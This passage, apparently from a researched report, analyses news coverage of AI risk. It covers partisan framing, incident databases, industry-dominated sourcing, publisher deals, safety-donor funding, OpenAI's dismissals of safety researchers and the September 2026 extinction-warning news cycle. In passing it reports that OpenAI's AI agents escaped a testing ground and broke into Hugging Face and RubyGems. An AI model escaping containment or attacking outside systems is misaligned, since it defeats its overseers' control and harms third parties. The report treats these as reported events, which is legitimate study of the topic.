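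The instructions in the appendix mistakenly define existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, the same wording they use for ethical problems. GPT-4o still recognised nearly all the existential cases, presumably because the category's name was clear enough.

Existential risk appeared in 6.7% of North American articles that reported harm, compared with 9.0% in Europe and the Middle East. In another study, 20.1% of US articles that reported harm mentioned system safety, so perhaps a third of system safety coverage concerns catastrophe and the rest concerns more ordinary failures. This estimate is rough because the two studies sorted their summaries differently and the North American figure includes Canada.

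The low figure for the environment is less easily explained by classification error, since GPT-4o classified all 18 environmental summaries in the test set correctly. "Socioeconomic and environmental" harm is the most common domain in the American articles, but very little of it concerns the environment, so the name of a broad category can mislead. Allaham and colleagues called the near absence of environmental coverage "perplexing", given how prominent and divisive climate policy is. The articles they studied end in October 2024, so they can't show whether the later expansion of data centres changed this.

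### Left- and right-leaning outlets

For the United States, Allaham and colleagues grouped outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The left- and right-leaning outlets differed most over economic harm and discrimination:

| Share of articles reporting harm | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
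| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets mentioned discrimination more often than left-leaning ones, but the two sides meant different things by it. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a woman, eight months pregnant, whom police arrested after facial recognition software wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect. Right-leaning outlets objected that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT's answers were skewed against conservatives.

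Coverage of misuse split in the same way, with both sides presenting AI as a political danger but fearing different uses of it. Writers on the right warned that the government would use AI to "push a leftist agenda", while those on the left feared that AI would help conspiracy theorists spread baseless claims of voter fraud.

The researchers found less partisan language in the articles on system safety, but left- and right-leaning outlets covered different risks. Right-leaning outlets focused on dangerous capabilities and the end of humanity, while left-leaning outlets focused on systems that were unreliable or easy to manipulate. In the articles on human-computer interaction, left-leaning outlets worried about doctors who accept a program's output without enough scrutiny, while right-leaning outlets worried about loneliness. The researchers give examples of these differences rather than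 counts.

The 27-country study does count articles that mention extinction, and its result is in the same direction. Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 9.1% of right-leaning articles that reported harm and 6.8% of left-leaning ones. Environmental risk was more common in the left-leaning articles (2.4%) than in the right-leaning ones (0.7%). Some regional figures rest on very few articles. For example, existential risk appeared in 23.1% of right-leaning articles in Australia and New Zealand, which could be 3 articles out of 13.

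The results for the American groups also need careful interpretation because of the outlets in each group. The right-leaning group has only about 460 articles, and more than half come from the blog Hot Air and the conservative media monitor NewsBusters. NewsBusters exists to criticise liberal bias in the media, so it will naturally look for the same bias in chatbots. In the right-of-centre group, over 90% of the articles come from Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business. That group had the highest share of socioeconomic harm, 40.2%, probably more because of its business focus than its politics.

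Fox News isn't among the main outlets in either group, but Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, examined its AI coverage since ChatGPT's release. Hansen found that the network presents AI risk mainly as a threat from China, as ideological overreach by "the Left" and as something for individuals to deal with themselves. The second theme closely matches what Allaham and colleagues found in other right-leaning outlets.

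Hansen calls this pattern a "red-techno scare", a modern form of anti-communism, and argues that it limits which government responses seem legitimate. For example, someone who thinks the main danger is that China will win has a reason to oppose rules that might slow American companies. Hansen openly judges the coverage by a political ideal, AI that helps people flourish, so a reader who doesn't share it could accept the description of the themes and still reject the label.

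CaMP Anthropology's *American Paranoia* (2024), an essay comparing the stories outlets tell about AI, argues instead that political leaning makes little difference, and that writers at Fox News and The New York Times alike describe AI in "a profoundly paranoid way". This is compatible with Hansen, because two outlets can be equally fearful in tone and still disagree about who is to blame. But the essay interprets a selection of coverage and doesn't measure how common such fear is. Most studies of tone have found far more favourable articles than the essay suggests.

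British research suggests these partisan patterns aren't fixed. As Allaham and colleagues report, Brennen found in 2018 that right-leaning UK outlets emphasised economics and national security, while left-leaning ones emphasised bias and privacy. In the later American articles, right-leaning outlets mentioned economic harm least and discrimination most. Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation in UK headlines from early 2023.

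### Changes in the harms reported since 2022

Both studies by Allaham and colleagues stop in October 2024, and neither tracks changes from year to year. Databases of AI incidents help fill this gap. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor relies on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor counts events rather than articles, so a scandal that many outlets cover can count the same as one that a single outlet reports. It classes an event as an incident if it has already caused harm and as a hazard if it could plausibly do so.

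In February 2026 the OECD used the monitor to examine how media attention moves between its 14 themes, which include synthetic media (such as deepfakes), child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It found that some themes took up a growing share of the coverage, some took up a shrinking share (which doesn't necessarily mean fewer reports), and others drew attention only occasionally.

Volunteers add media reports of AI going wrong to a separate collection, the AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026) analysed for TIME. Reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had more than all of 2024. Reports of malicious use grew eightfold from 2022. In 2025, reports of misinformation and discrimination fell, while those involving human-computer interaction rose. That domain came last in all six countries up to October 2024, so it has since gained attention,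 at least in this database.

In its roundup for early 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) reported that deepfake scams were still prominent, and described a "pronounced cluster" of incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It also noted that scammers often exploit locally trusted people or institutions, which makes reporting in languages other than English especially valuable. Research limited to English, including both studies by Allaham and colleagues, is likely to miss many of these scams.

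According to the OECD, media coverage of AI incidents has grown, but it has fallen as a share of all AI news because coverage of other AI topics has grown faster.

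## Why does AI coverage so often follow the companies?

AI companies influence the news about AI by supplying many of the people reporters quote and many of the events they cover, by paying some publishers, and by deciding what their employees may disclose. The evidence on sources and topics is fairly good because researchers have counted them, but the evidence on payments and limits on disclosure consists mostly of individual cases.

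### Who gets quoted

The best-known figures come from *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), which examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. A third of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. Industry supplied almost twice as many sources as academia and six times as many as government. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

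*UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), an Oxford Internet Institute press release, gives the first of these figures as a third of the articles, but Nielsen later gave it as a third of the individual sources. His version is probably right, since he co-wrote the study. It is also the weaker claim, because an article that quotes one executive may also quote three critics.

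Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that The New York Times relied more heavily on industry. In its articles from January to March 2024, 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology, and only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called people from technology companies "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

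She did the research for the New Protagonist Network, which, according to its *Insight Session*, aims to help a group of experts shape public debate about AI. The network therefore has an interest in showing that the press neglects such experts. The sample also seems broad. One article covers a lawsuit by Musk's company X against researchers who had studied hateful posts on its platform. AI appears to be a side issue in that story, and general technology news will naturally quote many people from technology companies.

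In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) examined who interprets AI for the reader in 1,588 articles from November 2020 to November 2022. The articles came from one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of Switzerland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eleven coders recorded every frame, such as AI as progress or AI as a moral problem, and who voiced it. The last column below shows the shares recalculated without journalists.

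| Speaker | Share of all frames | Share without journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | – |
| Business | 13.4% | 36% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 31% |
| Experts who are not scientists | 6.3% | 17% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 9% |
| Others | 3.0% | 8% |

With journalists excluded, business's share is close to the British figure from 2018, but scientists' share is not much smaller. Zai and colleagues had expected business to dominate but concluded that it did not.

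Business people and politicians were the most enthusiastic about AI and tended to stress its economic benefits. Civil society, including digital rights groups, was the most critical and described AI as a catastrophe more often than as a salvation. Scientists mostly spoke in AI's favour, although articles that quoted them were also more likely to discuss what it can't yet do. A newspaper that quoted university scientists instead of business executives might therefore still publish mostly positive coverage of AI.

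Journalists themselves voiced nearly two thirds of the frames, often presenting AI as progress. If reporters supply most of the interpretation, their choice of sources can't fully explain favourable coverage. However, a reporter may repeat an executive's view without attributing it, and the coders would then have counted it as the reporter's own.

The counting method makes a large difference. When Zai and colleagues repeated the count with software that recognises names, politicians came first with 33%, and journalists fell to 15%. The software counts people who appear as the subject of a sentence, whether or not they express a view on AI. Journalists seldom name themselves in their own articles.

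Journalists can quote industry often without hyping AI. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found that the coverage was more critical than earlier research had suggested, although it also showed a fascination with systems like ChatGPT.

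### What counts as news

In the three US dailies that Vicsek and colleagues studied, articles that quoted only sources with a stake in AI were mostly favourable, though the articles' subjects may partly explain this. Companies often provide the subject too. Nearly 60% of the articles in the British study focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, including smartphones and running shoes. The outlets also regularly covered start-ups, investments, takeovers and conferences.

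A product launch takes little work to report. The company sets the date, writes a press release, provides pictures and offers an executive for interview, so a reporter can finish the story the same day. Communication researchers call this kind of help an information subsidy because it lowers the cost of producing news. Companies provide the same help when they announce a funding round or publish a study of their own model.

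The news media's preference for events limits coverage of slow harms more than coverage of harms in general. A wrongful arrest has a date, a victim and usually a court file. Someone who grows dependent on a chatbot does so in private over many months, and there is no particular day on which it becomes news. This may be one reason why Allaham and colleagues found so little coverage of over-reliance and emotional dependence.

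It also limits coverage of risks that only the company knows about, which can't become news until someone discloses them. Even stories that are alarming and unflattering to a company may then begin with its own statement. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

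Marisa Porto, who holds a chair in local news at the University of North Carolina, thinks AI coverage lacks follow-up. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, she lists questions that reporters seldom return to, such as whether a product worked, whether people adopted it and what the trade-offs were. By the time these questions have answers, newsrooms have usually moved on to another launch.

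Felix Simon, a researcher who has studied AI coverage at Oxford, told Straight Arrow News that journalists tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. He describes a cycle in which wild expectations lead to utopian and dystopian stories, and more careful coverage follows only months later. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic says reporters flock to the same story because their colleagues are discussing it on social media. But he also defends some of this coverage, saying that if the head of an AI company predicts that its product will put most people out of work, reporters have to ask about it.

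Product launches probably have more effect on which stories newspapers choose than on how they judge AI, since Paluch found little sign that OpenAI's releases abruptly changed the tone of coverage.

### Reporters' time and expertise

Checking a company's claim takes longer than repeating it. A reporter who doubts the result of a safety test has to understand the test, find a researcher who can judge it and, often, obtain a model or document that the company controls.

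Newsrooms have fewer specialist reporters to cover AI. Brennen, the lead author of the British study, told the Oxford Internet Institute that AI coverage had developed while publishers were cutting specialist reporting, including science and technology journalism. Porto likewise says news organisations can hardly afford deeper reporting on AI, or on anything else, in the current economy. If Hashim's estimate of about 20 full-time AI journalists worldwide is even roughly right, general reporters must write most of the coverage.

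Some specialists do have years of experience. Rocket Drew of The Information and Jared Perlo of NBC News discussed their work and the barriers they face on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* in December 2026. Lawfare credits them with many scoops and says their reporting helps lawmakers and regulators keep track of the field. Because a scoop is a story other outlets didn't have, such reporting depends less on announcements sent to everyone.

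Barakat sees the vocabulary of The New York Times as another sign of weak technical reporting. The word "chatbot" occurred 180 times in her sample, while "large language models" and "natural language processing", terms for the technology behind chatbots, occurred fewer than 20 times. She argues that vague language benefits the companies. But "chatbot" is the word most readers know, and a reporter who avoids jargon may still understand the technology.

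A better test would compare how specialist and general reporters at the same newspaper cover the same launch. None of these studies does this, so the effect of expertise is plausible but unmeasured.

### Money from AI companies

Many publishers now sell AI companies the right to use their articles. The Associated Press signed an agreement with OpenAI in July 2023, and Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider, followed in December. The Financial Times made a deal in April 2024. The next month, News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed a deal that the Journal reported could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

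Other publishers have sued AI companies, and some have both sued and made deals. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, then licensed its articles to Amazon in May 2025. Eight newspapers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital sued OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2024. Two News Corp companies sued the AI search company Perplexity in October 2024, five months after News Corp made a deal with OpenAI.

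Either relationship could affect the news. A publisher that hopes to renew a contract with an AI company has a reason to avoid offending it, while one that is suing an AI company has a reason to emphasise the harm AI does. This could happen without an order from management, since reporters and editors usually know where their employer's income comes from.

No published study appears to have tested whether deals or lawsuits change how a publisher covers AI. A good study would compare a newspaper's coverage before and after it signed a deal, and do the same over the same months for similar newspapers that hadn't signed one. Without those other newspapers, a researcher could mistake a general change in the news for an effect of the deal.

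The dates of the existing studies allow some limited conclusions. The Wall Street Journal was already favourable to AI in 2021 and 2022, about two years before News Corp's deal, so the deal can't have caused that tone. Barakat's sample from The New York Times begins days after the newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Two thirds of the people quoted came from commercial technology, so the lawsuit evidently didn't stop the newspaper from relying on the industry for quotations.

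Ownership is another possible influence. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, a major AI developer, has owned The Washington Post since 2013. Yet the Post was the most critical of the three dailies in 2021 and 2022. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI's departing employees could lose their equity if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. Less than two weeks later, Vox's parent company announced a licensing deal with OpenAI. These cases show that commercial ties don't always prevent critical reporting, but they can't show how many stories nobody pursued.

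### Money from donors concerned about AI safety

Donors who want to make AI safer also fund journalism. Tarbell, where Hashim works, supports reporters at established newsrooms and gives grants for reporting on AI. Its donors have included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

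Critics such as Weiss-Blatt argue that this money helps spread the "AI panic". They say donors who already believe AI threatens humanity are paying for news that will persuade others. Tarbell replies that newsrooms keep full editorial control and that donors have no say in what its reporters write.

That reply addresses interference in particular articles, but not the donors' decision to fund AI coverage or Tarbell's choice of whom to support. A newsroom could control every word of an article and still publish more about AI's dangers than it would have without the grant. Because so few journalists cover AI full-time, even a small number of funded posts could noticeably affect coverage.

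The same concern applies to gifts from the industry. In July 2023 OpenAI gave $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news organisations, to help them experiment with AI. A local newsroom that uses the money well may come to see AI mainly as a useful tool. The safety donors' money often pays for the reporter who writes about AI, so it is tied more directly to coverage than a licensing fee, which goes to the publisher as a whole.

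As with the publishers' deals, no one seems to have compared coverage before and after the funding to test its effect. The funding hadn't made extinction a leading theme in the coverage that Allaham and colleagues studied, at least until October 2024.

### Access and the risk to insiders

Much of the information the public might want about AI risk exists only inside the companies. They run the safety tests, hold the results and see the early signs that a model is behaving badly. A reporter who wants more than the official version needs an employee willing to talk, and that employee has usually signed a confidentiality agreement.

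In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Most had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and about half stayed anonymous, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. In the letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, they explained that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct, but no law yet applied to many of the risks that worried them.

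OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was needed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that the company also set up an anonymous hotline for employees and said it was removing some of the harsher terms that Vox had exposed. A hotline may alert management to a problem, but it doesn't inform the public. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan later asked the company about its protections for whistleblowers, writing that they wanted to know whether the federal government should intervene.

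Restrictions can also affect research before any reporter sees it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish work on the risks of AGI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was suitable to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. This is one former employee's account, but it describes how a risk could go unreported even if no journalist chose to ignore it.

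OpenAI has fired people over how they handled information more than once. In 2024 it fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. The two reporters learned of it from a person with knowledge of the matter, so the firings hadn't stopped everyone from talking to the press.

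In the most recent case, OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". A week later the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership, and the company replied the next morning, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

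The researchers say that OpenAI put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three fear that how OpenAI has spoken about the dismissals will discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

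OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told CBS News that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, and it said in its later statement that its work requires a high degree of trust. According to ABC News, the company did not give more specific reasons. The dismissals alone don't prove retaliation, because an employer can have good reason to punish careless handling of secrets, particularly when a leak could help someone misuse a powerful model.

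Neither account suggests that the researchers leaked to journalists. The case still matters for the press because outside evaluators can give reporters information that doesn't come from the company's announcements. METR, for example, published a detailed report on the break-in in late August. If OpenAI's employees become more cautious with evaluators, reporters will have less independent information, whichever account of the dismissals is correct.

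## What happened when extinction warnings led the news in September 2026?

On 8 September 2026 a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Within a week the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed that AI development must slow down, President Trump had dismissed the danger, and extinction warnings were at or near the top of US television news. Allaham and colleagues had found that about 3% of AI articles up to October 2024 mentioned extinction.

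The dates and the words are well documented, but no one appears to have published a count of stories or airtime for those weeks.

### The run-up

Warnings of this kind had been on television for some time, usually as one item among several. On the morning of 19 September 2025, CNN (2025) ran a segment on researchers' "doomsday warning" in a half-hour that also covered television licences and the Farm Aid concert. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation in an ABC News interview, *Anthropic's CEO raises concerns over rapidly developing AI technology* (2026). Two weeks later, in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport accused the industry of stoking fear about its own products, which was later one of the main objections to the September coverage.

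In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave reporters an incident to connect to the warnings. Later that month more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

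Some people still thought the press was neglecting the dangers of AI. *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind*, a column published in The Spectator on 4 September 2026, described a Russian drone that had killed three civilians at a Ukrainian petrol station after its onboard chip chose the final target. The news got a few paragraphs in a few outlets. On the same weekend, by the columnist's own "unscientific count", the mainstream media carried 156 articles about hosepipe bans. Coxon resigned four days after the column appeared.

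### From a resignation to the top of the news

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he didn't call it fake. He said that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

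Support from his colleagues made Coxon's post harder to dismiss as one man's opinion. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Two more of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account.

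Coxon had also given The Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview, so a full newspaper story was ready when he posted. On 9 September the public broadcaster PBS opened its evening programme with him. By then the post had more than 70 million views, according to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). The same day, Fox News' *Special Report* promoted anchor Bret Baier's interview with him, according to a Daily Wire opinion piece that calls the whole affair hysteria. In Britain, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate wasn't unreasonable.

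Politicians joined in within about 48 hours. Lichtenberg reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", that Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and that a former British Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence.

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", whose title echoes the employees' letter. He wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, citing the Hugging Face break-in as one reason. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Hours before the essay appeared, The Wall Street Journal had revealed that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service for programmers.

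ABC's *This Week* opened the next morning with the words "A.I. doomsday", and Coxon was among the guests. Host George Stephanopoulos said that "extreme worry" about AI's existential risk had become mainstream that week, according to ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 9-13-26* (2026). He added that other insiders had issued warnings for years.

Trump responded the same weekend. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but offered no details, blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said he didn't want to lose America's lead over China, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Fox News' *Trump shreds AI doomer 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he went further in a call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax".

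### Did the evening newscasts lead with it?

The claim that ABC and NBC led their evening newscasts with the dangers of AI on Monday 14 September comes from media critics who disliked the coverage. The date can be inferred from Bonilla's post making the claim, which was published at 1.11 the next morning. He called AI the "consensus top story" and objected to how ABC and NBC covered it, but praised CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves. His wording suggests that all three networks led with AI but differed in tone.

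Graham (2026) quotes some of the television coverage in *Networks embrace their latest form of panic*. On NBC's breakfast programme *Today* on 14 September, Savannah Guthrie began with "Doomsday warning!" and asked a guest from The Atlantic how worried people should be, to which he replied, "Extremely worried." Graham also quotes David Muir opening ABC's *World News Tonight* with "President Trump rejecting the new and dire warnings about AI".

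Graham dates Muir's opening to 15 September, a day after the newscast that Bonilla criticised. Either ABC led with the subject on two consecutive evenings or one of the critics has the wrong date. ABC's transcript confirms that the story was prominent on the Sunday, so a lead on Monday is easy to believe. There is less evidence for NBC's evening newscast, since Graham's quotations from NBC come from the morning. Both men have a motive to make the coverage sound overexcited, but neither has an obvious motive to invent a running order that millions of viewers saw.

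The evening newscasts matter because they reach so many people. In the week of 29 June, ABC's averaged 8.1 million viewers, NBC's 6.2 million and CBS's 3.8 million, according to ratings in The Daily Beast. Many of these viewers don't follow AI and would never have seen Coxon's post otherwise.

Other outlets also featured the story prominently on the same Monday. On national public radio that morning, *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* (Ruwitch and Martínez, 2026) linked the executives' statements to a string of security incidents and the resignation. PBS News covered the story again that evening in *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls to rein in rapidly* (2026).

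The headline on Fox News' all-day live blog shows how quickly the president could change the subject of a story. At 9.31 a.m. it was *Sam Altman warns of 2 ways AI progress could go badly* (Sorace, 2026). By 7.02 p.m. it was *Trump blasts AI 'conspiracy' as Altman, Amodei warn of dangers* (Sorace and Price, 2026). Fox's AI newsletter changed in the same direction, leading with *Researcher delivers extinction warning* (Fox News, 2026) on 11 September and with Trump's "hoax" remark six days later.

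### The 2023 letters

Extinction had been in the headlines twice before, in the spring of 2023. In March, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many AI researchers warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" in an open letter asking companies to pause development of more powerful systems. In May, researchers and company heads signed the one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Hinton left Google the same month so he could speak freely.

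In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) points out how much the two episodes have in common. In both, a new model had alarmed people, insiders spoke of an uncontrolled race, and signatories or executives asked for a slowdown that no government had imposed. Investors then put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI.

The 2023 letters made news, but extinction didn't become a regular subject. Allaham and colleagues' low figure for existential risk is an average over nearly three years, a period that includes both letters. A burst of a few weeks could disappear in that average, so it doesn't show how large the spikes were, only that they were too brief to change the overall balance.

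For individual resignations there is a rough measure of reach. Lichtenberg compared the number of views that three departing researchers' posts received on X:

| Researcher | Left | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | over 100 million |

Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril". A post's view count can exceed the number of people who saw it, since one user may see it several times, and Sharma's figure covers only the first 48 hours. The gap is still too wide for these differences to explain.

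### Why this warning spread further

Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed Coxon, gave PBS several reasons why Coxon's warning drew attention. Coxon was leaving the industry and no longer had a stake in it, he had worked at two of the top companies, his claims were severe, and they came after AI systems had hacked other organisations. The timing also helps explain why Sharma's post drew less attention, because he resigned five months before the Hugging Face break-in.

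Lichtenberg stresses that Coxon was addressing people who already distrusted the industry. Few Americans had strong feelings about data centres in 2023 or 2024, but opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of that year. This explanation is plausible, but Coxon's warning was not about electricity bills, and someone who objects to a nearby data centre may have no view on superintelligence.

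He also raises a less flattering possibility, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. A claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. Arbitrary factors, such as when a warning is posted or which large accounts share it, can determine which of several similar warnings spreads widely. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the 100 million views don't make Coxon more credible than Sharma, who said much the same to an audience a hundredth the size.

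These explanations are compatible, and one episode isn't enough to separate their effects. Coxon's post differed from Leike's and Sharma's in several ways at once: the incidents, the colleagues' public support, the newspaper interview and the public mood.

### How long it lasted

New events kept the story in the news through September. On the 16th, ABC News carried two wire reports on its site. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) covers the position Amodei and Altman share, and *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) covers the dispute over a coordinated slowdown. The next day the network carried Hinton's warning to Congress. The public radio programme On the Media devoted its 19 September episode to what it called a "feverish debate". On the 23rd the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic appealed to the United Nations, as ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global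 cooperation on AI* (2026) reports.

By 24 September, AI was losing its place at the top of the news. *Tom Llamas Covers Trump–Xi Summit, Miami Airport Scare, West Bank Attack* (De La Cruz, 2026) summarizes NBC's evening newscast for that day. It lists AI safety after a storm, a summit between Trump and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, and a speech by Israel's prime minister, though the list may not follow the order of the broadcast. The technology writer Karl Bode was already describing the "tail end of the news cycle" that same day.

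The networks were still covering AI danger at the end of September, as a political story centred on the president. Trump met AI executives at the White House on 29 September. The next day Houck (2026), in *We Are DOOMED*, another NewsBusters post, attacked ABC and CBS for complaining that the meeting had produced no regulation.

In early December a different warning was in the news, as technology companies urged a quick move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attack by quantum computers. Jennifer O'Connell (2026), in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, treated this as the latest in a long series of alarms. Extinction had led the news for perhaps two weeks, while AI danger more broadly remained a running story. It is unknown how steeply coverage fell between September and December, but a researcher could still count the minutes in recordings of the newscasts.

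### The charge that the warnings are a sales pitch

Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, which investors will pay only for an extraordinarily powerful technology. Warning that a product might end civilisation makes it sound that powerful. Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, also thinks apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and help the industry raise capital.

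Critics also accuse the companies of wanting rules that would burden smaller rivals more than themselves. Economists call this regulatory capture. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of it, and Bonilla accused the networks of campaigning for it.

Coxon doesn't fit either version well. Ramkumar noted that Coxon had left the industry and had nothing obvious to gain from regulation. Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan for controlling superintelligence would also be unlikely to reassure a buyer. Fox News reported that Altman delayed OpenAI's share sale amid the safety concerns, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the alarm was meant to help sell the shares.

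Serazio can answer part of this, because he says the effect occurs whether or not anyone intends it. But his own research gives that answer limited support. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they sold empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that AI companies prefer to advertise usefulness rather than doom. Investors may react differently from television viewers, but he would need evidence about investors to show that. Even if a warning helps sales, it could still be true.

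### The charge that reporters deferred to insiders

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, Ball complains that journalists hardly examined where the claims came from and assumed that the people who build a technology know best what it will do. He describes the *Newsnight* interview in which Victoria Derbyshire, told that a 10% chance of extinction was not unreasonable, could only say "Wow. Oh my god." Ball goes further in an earlier column, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), where he argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, since most of their predictions have been wrong.

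Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor and critic, wrote that the news media treat "the self-serving heads of companies that make AI as experts". He thinks reporters should have examined the executives' philosophy, including their belief in transcending human limits. Downes (2026) quotes Jarvis in *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story* and finds the article overstated and even crude, but writes that "it's not wrong".

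Bode (2026) is the harshest of these critics. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* calls the extinction claim wholly unsubstantiated and blames a press that depends on advertising and clicks. Some of his criticism is misdirected. He says Coxon expected software to gain human-level awareness, but Coxon's post was about self-improving superintelligence. The scenario Ramkumar described on PBS requires a system that ignores commands, but the system need not be conscious. Bode also emphasizes Coxon's four months at Anthropic but omits his longer time at OpenAI, where he helped train some of its most advanced models.

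The general complaint is stronger than Bode's version. Employees are good witnesses to what happened inside their companies, such as how an agent got out of a test. They have no comparable advantage in forecasting whether humanity will survive the next ten years, because nobody has observed anything similar. A reporter who moves from their testimony to their forecasts without noting the difference makes the forecasts seem more authoritative than they are.

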